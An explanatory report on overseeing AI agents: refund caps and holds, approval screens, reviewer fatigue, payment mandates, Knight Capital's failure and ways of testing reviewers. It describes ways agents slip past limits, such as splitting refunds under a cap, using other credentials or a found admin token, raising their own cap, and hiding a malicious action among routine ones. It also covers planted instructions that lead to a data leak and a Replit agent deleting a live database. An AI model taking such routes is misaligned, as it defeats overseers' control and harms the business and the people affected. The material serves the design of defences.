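| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group that wrote rules blocked the least overreach, although the software applied the rules correctly. It blocked all 31 overreach actions covered by a "never" rule. But most participants had chosen "ask", so the software showed them prompts for 199 of the 245 overreach actions, and they approved 133. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

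These participants approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided every action. They may have assumed that anything their rules hadn't stopped was fairly safe. But the two groups aren't fully comparable, because the participants who set rules never saw prompts for the kinds of action they had banned. Yan also added people to the rule-setting group after random assignment had ended, though the gap was similar without them. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rule-setting group's only statistically clear difference was from the group that decided every action.

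Completion was high with rules, and the other groups completed 94% and 97% of the required actions. The "never" rules blocked only 11 of 385 required actions. Rules saved 13 seconds compared with approving every action, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Rules might do better in a longer trial, since people write them once and benefit every day.

An "ask" rule leaves the decision to the user, who may be busy when the request arrives. A company can decide more in advance by prohibiting an action or setting a numerical limit.

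### A refund agent with caps and a hold

Suppose the marketplace lets an agent refund buyers. The agent can request one refund a minute, and the largest order is £400. A team leader reviews the refunds at 9 a.m. on weekdays and can cancel any that haven't gone out. The marketplace adds three limits in the payments system: £50 per refund, £1,000 in total in any 24 hours, and a 24-hour hold before the money leaves.

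The table gives the most the agent could pay out before the team leader next looks.

| Limits in force | Overnight on a weekday (24 hours) | Friday to Monday (72 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | £576,000 | £1,728,000 |
| Per-refund cap | £72,000 | £216,000 |
| Per-refund and daily caps | £1,000 | £3,000 |
| Both caps and the hold | £0 | £2,000 |

With both caps and the hold, the largest possible loss is

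$$D \times \left\lceil \frac{T-H}{24} \right\rceil$$

where *D* is the daily cap, *T* the longest time between checks and *H* the hold, both in hours. If the hold is at least as long as the gap between checks, the loss is zero. Over a weekend it isn't, and any refund the agent requests between Friday morning and Sunday morning has gone by Monday at nine. If the cap reset at midnight instead of covering any 24 hours, the agent could use it on Friday, on Saturday and early on Sunday, and the weekend loss would be £3,000.

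The per-refund cap doesn't change the largest possible daily loss once a daily cap is in place, but it limits a single wrong refund to £50. An agent could get round it by splitting a £120 refund into three of £40, so the marketplace should also limit the total for each order. A limit on the number of refunds would help the team leader, because £1,000 could otherwise reach her as a thousand refunds of £1. The figures assume she recognises a bad refund when she sees one.

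These limits make honest buyers wait a day for their money. In January, when buyers might be owed £3,000 a day, staff would have to handle the £2,000 above the cap. A manager could raise the cap for the month and forget to lower it, much as nobody removed the marketplace's Christmas freeze rule.

The hold is also only a chance to veto a refund, so the refund goes out if nobody looks. The marketplace could instead keep the money until the team leader has opened the list. The weekend loss would then be zero, but some buyers would wait three days for their refunds.

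The same idea works for other actions. A storage company can keep deleted data recoverable for a week, which would have given PocketOS time to object. For reversible actions, Yan suggests either a short countdown during which the user can cancel or an option to undo the action afterwards. Keeping data longer uses more storage, and undoing an action can't make a leaked password secret again.

### A second approver

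For refunds above £50, the agent could prepare the payment and the team leader could release it, using a credential that the agent can't access. Her review catches a mistake only if she looks at something the agent didn't write, such as the buyer's photograph of the empty box. A second model that read the same text as the first would add little. Human approval takes staff time, and urgent requests at night may have to wait.

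A second check is most useful when the question is narrow. At Knight Capital in July 2012, the question would have been whether a technician had copied new code to all eight servers.

### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

Sculley and colleagues blamed Knight's loss on obsolete code. Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong, though Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

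The new code was for Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The technician failed to install it on one server. Knight had no procedure for a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. That server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that switched the old code on. The old code had originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the shares and did not retest the old code.

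On 1 August, 212 of the customer orders sent to the server that morning set off the old code, which kept sending new orders to the market after filling the original ones. In 45 minutes Knight made four million trades, which left it with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but the router generated the excess orders itself. The SEC suggests that a control could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The positions grew by almost $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop could have acted almost immediately.

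Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Before the opening, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

The router stayed connected to the market while engineers looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too. Losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so Knight needed an instruction to disconnect the router before investigating.

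### Checks before an order reaches an exchange

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC had adopted its market access rule, 15c3-5, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to have controls reasonably designed to reject an order before it enters the market if

- it would take the customer or the broker over a pre-set credit or capital limit
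- its price or size is outside set bounds, alone or together with other orders over a short period
- it looks like a duplicate
- it would break a regulation that applies before entry, or the customer may not trade that security.

The broker must keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't loosen them. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

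Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012. The company's first assessment had mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering whether the router could malfunction. It might have been more useful to ask more broadly what would stop the orders if the router went wrong.

Brokers also choose their own limits. *Market Access Rule*, published by the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, lists problems that examiners still find, such as unreasonable thresholds, order types that price controls don't cover, and outside tools that firms don't understand.

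A person may also be able to dismiss a check. On 2 May 2022, a mistaken order at Citigroup created a basket of shares worth $444 billion. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* describes a pop-up with 711 alerts, 65 of them hard blocks and the rest soft blocks that a trader could override. The pop-up showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could dismiss the soft blocks without scrolling.

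A hard block on an order's total value would have stopped the whole basket, but Citigroup had none. According to the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, more than a billion pounds' worth of erroneous orders went through. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the firm about £62 million in total. Code could have compared the total with a maximum and refused the order, as Google's local control system does with cooling settings. But a hard limit will sometimes stop a legitimate trade, so a firm needs a slower way to approve real exceptions.

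### What a signed mandate proves

Payment companies are building checks of this kind for AI agents that shop. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses *mandates*, digitally signed records of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) explains that mandates resemble the tokens websites use to grant one another limited, temporary access.

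Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shop signs the basket it is offering, and the final mandates for purchase and payment both contain a code calculated from that signed basket. If anyone attaches the approval to a different basket, the codes no longer match. Shops and payment companies must run these checks in ordinary software, so nothing the model writes can change the result.

A user who is present sees and approves the final basket. A user who is away approves limits beforehand, and the agent then signs for a basket within those limits and pays without anyone looking at it first.

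If the keys are secure and everyone follows the protocol, a valid mandate proves that the user, or a company trusted to act for her, authorised its terms and that nobody has altered them. It also ties the payment to a basket that the shop offered. It doesn't prove that the terms match what she asked for, because the agent writes them.

Suppose she asks for waterproof shoes for her son, and the agent writes "shoes, under £80". She glances at this, signs it and goes to work. A pair of men's canvas shoes at £75 passes every check. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated the information the agent relied on. The researchers tested the protocol on a system they had built because no complete public deployment was available, so there is little evidence yet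 from real purchases.

The signature could even make her position worse. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes mandates as strong evidence for the facts signed in them, and in a dispute the shop could produce one that permits the canvas shoes. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes a record of the consumer's specific instructions and the agent's dealings with the retailer. This record would help her if it included her own words as well as the agent's version of them.

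Enforcing a budget across several purchases requires a running total as well as a signature. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. If the agent has already spent $240 in three shops, a fourth purchase of $80 exceeds the budget, even though the payment credential is still valid and the fourth shop has done nothing wrong. In a draft framework in September, EMVCo (2026), which manages technical standards for card payments, proposed a shared record of what users have authorised.

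Visa, Mastercard and Ant International are working on common standards for identifying agents while keeping their own risk controls, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). Identification would help shops turn away unknown agents, but a well-known agent can still buy the wrong item.

### Other routes to the same action

A limit fails if an agent can take the same action with another credential or by another route. The refund agent might be able to issue vouchers through the marketing system, where the £1,000 cap doesn't apply. If the marketplace runs five copies of the agent, each with its own credential and cap, the largest weekend loss is £10,000 instead of £2,000. And if an agent finds an administrator's token, as PocketOS's agent found one for its hosting company, the cap on its own credential no longer limits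 it.

An agent that can edit the payments system's settings can raise its own cap, and a hurried employee can raise it for the agent to clear the queue. The market access rule deals with a similar problem by preventing a broker's customers from controlling the broker's financial controls.

To find these routes, the marketplace should start at the payments system and list every credential that can send money to a buyer, including those that nobody meant the agent to have. Staff could then use each credential to try to send an unapproved £51 refund to a test account, and see which attempts succeed.

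A single cap in the payments system on the combined total of refunds and vouchers from all credentials would also cover routes that nobody had found, as long as they passed through that system. It wouldn't cover transfers made directly at the bank. To limit those, the marketplace could pay refunds from a separate account holding only £5,000. An agent that got round every other limit could then lose no more than the balance, provided it couldn't reach the main account or top up the small one.

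## Choosing which actions need a person, and testing the review

Caps and a separate account limit how much money the marketplace's refund agent can lose, but someone still has to decide which of its actions a person should review. Reviewers have limited time, and they tend to read less carefully as the queue grows.

### Attention as a budget

Suppose a person reviews *N* actions a day, a share *p* of them are harmful, and she catches a share *c* of the harmful ones. The number of harmful actions that pass is

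$$N \times p \times (1-c)$$

In practice *c* tends to fall as *N* rises, so she can miss harmful actions in a long queue that she would have caught in a short one. If *c* stayed constant, each additional review could only help.

Suppose a coding agent performs 200 actions a day, two of them harmful, and a developer has 50 minutes a day for approvals. She can divide that time among all 200 actions, or among ten that software has picked out as risky.

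| | All 200 actions | 10 chosen actions |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each | 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Harmful actions she sees | 2 (*p* = 1%) | 1.5 (*p* = 15%) |
| Share of those she catches | 15% | 60% |
| Harmful actions she approves | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Harmful actions nobody reviews | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total that pass | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The catch rates are assumptions, close to those in Anthropic's test and Yan's study. The result also depends on how well the software chooses actions for review. With these rates, the shorter queue is better only if it contains more than a quarter of the harmful actions, since 0.25 × 60% = 15%, the catch rate for the full queue. Ten actions picked at random would contain 5% of them on average, and 1.94 harmful actions a day would pass. If an automatic check also stopped 80% of the harmful actions among the 190 that the software didn't choose, the number passing each day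 would fall from 1.1 to 0.7.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that an organisation sees only the errors its reviewers catch. The developer catches 0.3 harmful actions a day with the long queue and 0.9 with the short one, so the developer's manager could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent has become three times as dangerous.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in her first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review until she catches only 20% of dangerous actions. When the software referred all 125 test actions to her, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it referred 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan built the fatigue into the simulation, so the results show its effects but not how quickly real people tire.

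The same simulation suggests that an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action behind many routine ones. With 50 routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time when the software referred 88% of them to the reviewer. When the software referred 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 routine actions.

A company that doubts its reviewers may send them more cases, which could make their reviews worse. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how many cases people must review for an agent to reach a given reliability, holding the reviewers' success rate fixed. Lowering that rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to review by 23 percentage points, to 76%. With that much extra work, real reviewers' success rate might fall below 80%.

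### Sorting actions by harm

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an approval gate with rules that block some actions, rules that allow others, and a person who decides the rest. The blocking rules take priority. Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. Who would be harmed also matters, and Yan labels tools partly by whether they affect anyone besides the user.

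The marketplace might sort its agent's actions like this:

| Action | Can the marketplace undo it? | Likely harm if wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | Little | Allow |
| Refund up to £50 after a day's hold | Yes, during the hold | £50, to the marketplace | Allow, within the daily cap |
| Freeze a seller's payouts | Yes, but not the bills she misses | Thousands of pounds, to the seller | Ask a person |
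| Change a seller's bank details | Not after the next payout | A week's sales, to the seller | Ask a person |
| Delete sales records | No | Lost evidence for any appeal | Block |

If the marketplace counted only its own losses, it might let the agent freeze sellers freely and spend its reviewers' time on £60 refunds.

Sending every unlisted action to a person is a cautious default, but each new tool adds to the review queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds that limit, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Without a limit, reviewers will probably read faster to keep up.

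Reasonable people will also sort actions differently. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Simulated reviewers are only a rough substitute for people, but the difference suggests that sorting depends on how much risk is acceptable as well as on facts about each action. The marketplace should therefore name the person who decided how much risk to accept and record the reasons.

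### Approving single actions

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* covers 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen could ask for approval while the agent worked, and most of those asked about one command or tool call at a time.

An action can look harmless on its own and still complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Several steps later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

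The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
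| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Spelling out the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Frequent unsafe requests gave people a reason to keep reading, as in Yan's study, yet people with the best screen still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

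Better screens take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 200 requests would take almost two hours and ten would take under six minutes, so better screens are practical only if a company sends few requests.

### Approving plans and exceptions

A person can approve a whole plan once if software keeps the agent within its limits. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on a laboratory instrument. Before the agent starts, a researcher sees the objective, the method, which sample wells it may use and how many injections it may make. Nothing can run until she approves. The agent then works without further approval, and the software checks every submission against the approved limits.

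Those checks are essential because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later command. Suppose the marketplace recalls a faulty kettle. A team leader could approve one plan to refund the 60 buyers up to £40 each, and the payments system could then reject a refund for any other order. If she approved only "Refund the kettle buyers", the agent might also refund people who had bought a different kettle.

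An approved plan is like the standing permission from "don't ask again", except that it ends with the task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests letting one approval cover several tool calls only within explicit limits, and asking again when the agent needs more access. It also suggests approving limited exploration first, since an agent may need less access to choose a plan than to carry it out. For example, a team leader could let the agent list the kettle orders before she decides whether it may refund them.

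With approval by exception, the agent acts freely inside a boundary and asks for approval only when it needs to cross it. The boundary is often a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of a computer. Codex works this way. The survey of agent products cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%.

This design is only as safe as the boundary. In July 2025 an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a live database. The survey traces this to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live systems during development work. Users also tend to widen boundaries to get a task done and rarely narrow them afterwards. The survey found only two products that supported narrowing them.

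Some systems flag actions for review when they are unusual, rather than when they cross a fixed boundary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this monitoring needs a signal that distinguishes bad actions from unusual ones. A rush of refunds after a product recall is unusual but proper, and one false £20 refund a day might never stand out. The paper recommends combining review designs according to the stakes, with individual approval for actions above a set value or where the people affected are vulnerable.

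### PegasusAI Studio

PegasusAI Studio helps scientists build and run large computations on shared computers with the help of AI agents. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe three levels of autonomy:

- **Assist:** the agent answers questions and proposes changes, which the user makes.
- **Approve:** the agent makes changes and runs commands, but needs confirmation for the riskier ones.
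- **Autopilot:** the agent acts without confirmation.

The default is "approve". The agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before writing elsewhere in her home directory, partly because it could otherwise change its own permission settings. It must also ask before submitting any job to the shared computers, even if she has switched off confirmation for routine commands.

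The developers haven't moved any class of action to autopilot. They write that "autonomy must follow evidence", and want to know that an action works reliably without human correction before they stop asking the user about it. Resubmitting a job after a repair is one candidate for autopilot. When a run fails, Studio records whether the user asked the agent for help, whether she ran the job again and how the new run ended. It then prompts her to say whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem.

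This is better evidence than a count of approvals, since people may approve repairs they haven't read. It will still miss a repair that lets the job finish with a wrong scientific result. The developers had no answers to analyse when they wrote the paper, and most users so far were the developers or collaborators who already knew the underlying software. Nobody has therefore yet had to apply Studio's company-style policy for granting autonomy.

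### Testing whether the review is real

A setting called "approve" doesn't prove that anyone is reviewing the agent's actions. If approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than it is configured to have, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026).

The override rate is easy to collect but, like the bank's 1%, means little on its own. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high rate doesn't prove good review either, because the reviewer may be overruling correct decisions. The company has to read a sample of the cases to find out whether the reviewer decided them correctly. It should also avoid setting a target for overrides, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting cases at random.

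A very short time per case can show that review was only a formality, as Cigna's 1.2 seconds did, but a longer time doesn't prove that review took place, because a case may stay open while the reviewer is away. A log of which documents the reviewer opened is more informative. If a competent reviewer needs more time than the process allows, Ghanem recommends removing the action from the approval queue and letting the machine act within preset limits.

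The company can test the reviewer directly by planting errors. It adds a proposal it knows to be wrong, records what she does, and makes sure the action can't go ahead if she approves it. If she catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Even this rough estimate takes 40 working days if she does ten reviews a day and sees one planted error every other day. The errors also have to resemble real ones, since a refund of £9,999,999 would be too easy to spot.

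Reid and colleagues suggest comparing the errors reviewers catch at their normal workload with those that careful, unhurried review finds in the same cases. If the unhurried reviewers find 80% of the errors and the usual team finds 40%, the company needs more staff or fewer cases. If both find 40%, extra time won't help, and the problem may be the information on the screen or the reviewers' training.

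In a blind second review, another person judges a sample of cases without seeing the score or the first decision. Suppose she reads 100 approved payments and would have refused 12, and an investigation finds that nine of those 12 were wrongly approved. The first review then let through at least nine bad payments of the 100. The sample has to include approvals, because rechecking only refusals can't reveal mistaken approvals. Ghanem also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, which shows how often its answer changes theirs.

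None of these tests establishes that review improves the final result. To find out, the marketplace could randomly assign half of 1,000 flagged sellers to the analyst and half to the software, then investigate them all. Suppose the analyst's group has 20 wrongful freezes and £30,000 of fraud, and the software's group has 60 wrongful freezes and £26,000 of fraud. Review then spares 40 honest sellers from a freeze, at a cost of £4,000 in extra fraud plus the analyst's wages. Because the trial exposes some sellers to unreviewed freezes, the marketplace should keep those freezes short and compensate anyone it wrongs.

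The ability to stop an agent also needs testing. Ghanem recommends regular drills that measure how long a halt takes. Knight Capital learned from a real failure how long its own halt took.

### Detecting new connections

These tests apply only to reviews that a company knows about. At the bus company, the procurement analyst who dropped bidders based on their invoice scores had created a new decision that nobody reviewed, and the fraud team didn't know about it.

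A register of downstream systems would make such uses easier to find. For each system that reads the fraud score, it would list the purpose, the decision rule and cut-off, the action that follows, the person responsible and the date of the last assessment. The fraud team could then warn everyone who uses the score before changing its scale.

A register is easy to neglect, so each system should also have its own key to read the scores. The analyst would have had to ask for one and explain what it was for. If his script had used the dashboard's key, the log might have shown the dashboard reading scores at three in the morning. Separate keys let the team cut off one system without disabling the others, and if keys expire after a year, someone has to confirm that each system still uses the scores.

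Keys can't always show whether a person or an agent acted. PegasusAI Studio has no shared credentials, and each agent works under its own user's identity, so every job can be traced to a person. But the scheduler records a job the agent submits as the user's own, so that record alone can't show which of them submitted it. A key also wouldn't stop the analyst from downloading the scores and emailing the file to a colleague.

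Changes to existing connections also need assessment. The bus company could require a new assessment whenever someone changes a cut-off, a default or a credential, and make it more thorough where the potential harm is greater. Before anyone lowers the supplier-blocking threshold from 80 to 70, the settings page could show how many more suppliers the lower threshold would have blocked last month. The assessor should also compare the result with the original process, a comparison the bus company never made.

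There seems to be no published trial of such a register, so the case for it rests on the failures it might have prevented. A register would also create work, so a company with hundreds of scores could start with those that affect people's money, jobs or access to services.

### When machine review catches more

If an automatic check catches more harmful actions than a person does, a company has a strong reason to replace the person with the check. Meyer's finding about decision aids also suggests this, as does *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a review of 420 papers. *AutoAnalysis* found that people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. But in studies that also tested AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

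*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of 106 experiments, in which combining a person with an AI improved results when the person was better at the task and worsened them when the AI was better. As models improve, more tasks will fall into the second group.

Even a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI could help if she saw only the cases the AI gets wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items. Sending people exactly those items would have raised accuracy from 68.9% to about 78%. The researchers tried to identify those items by the AI's confidence, but it was similar whether the AI was right or wrong, and accuracy reached only 69.3%.

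Requiring a person to sign off on every case is hard to justify when the answers can later be checked and the machine's are better. Turan makes the same distinction, and for checkable questions would test both people and the machine against the correct answers and use whichever does better. The company still needs people to run those tests. Reid and colleagues also suggest reserving some cases for people to decide, so that they keep the skill to notice the machine's mistakes.

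A machine can't look up the answer to some approval requests. Whether an agent may delete a database, for example, depends partly on whether the owner wants to keep it. The survey of agent products cites a system that predicted users' permission decisions with 85% accuracy. At that rate, it would get 30 of 200 decisions wrong, and even a correct prediction doesn't give the agent the owner's authority. A manager can exercise authority in advance, for instance by setting a cap on refunds instead of approving each one.

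A person may also know something that the machine doesn't, such as that a supplier phoned about its new bank account. The survey rightly argues that no model, however capable, can supply information missing from its instructions, but a company can often add that information. If the clerk records the phone call, the software can use it. A person's advantage lasts longer when the missing fact is a preference that the user hasn't yet formed or expressed. In that case, a clear question from the agent is more useful than a request for approval.

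Accountability is the third thing a person can provide. Reid and colleagues, comparing an agent with an apprentice, note that an AI can't be punished or held answerable for what it does. But a reviewer with a minute per case can't fairly be held responsible for the outcome. It makes more sense to hold accountable the manager who chose the rule, set the workload and saw the test results.

None of this has been shown to keep reviewers attentive over months of real work. Hossain and colleagues' sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and Turan's reviewer was simulated. The 60% catch rate for ten well-chosen requests might hold for a year, or the developer might start approving those without reading them too.
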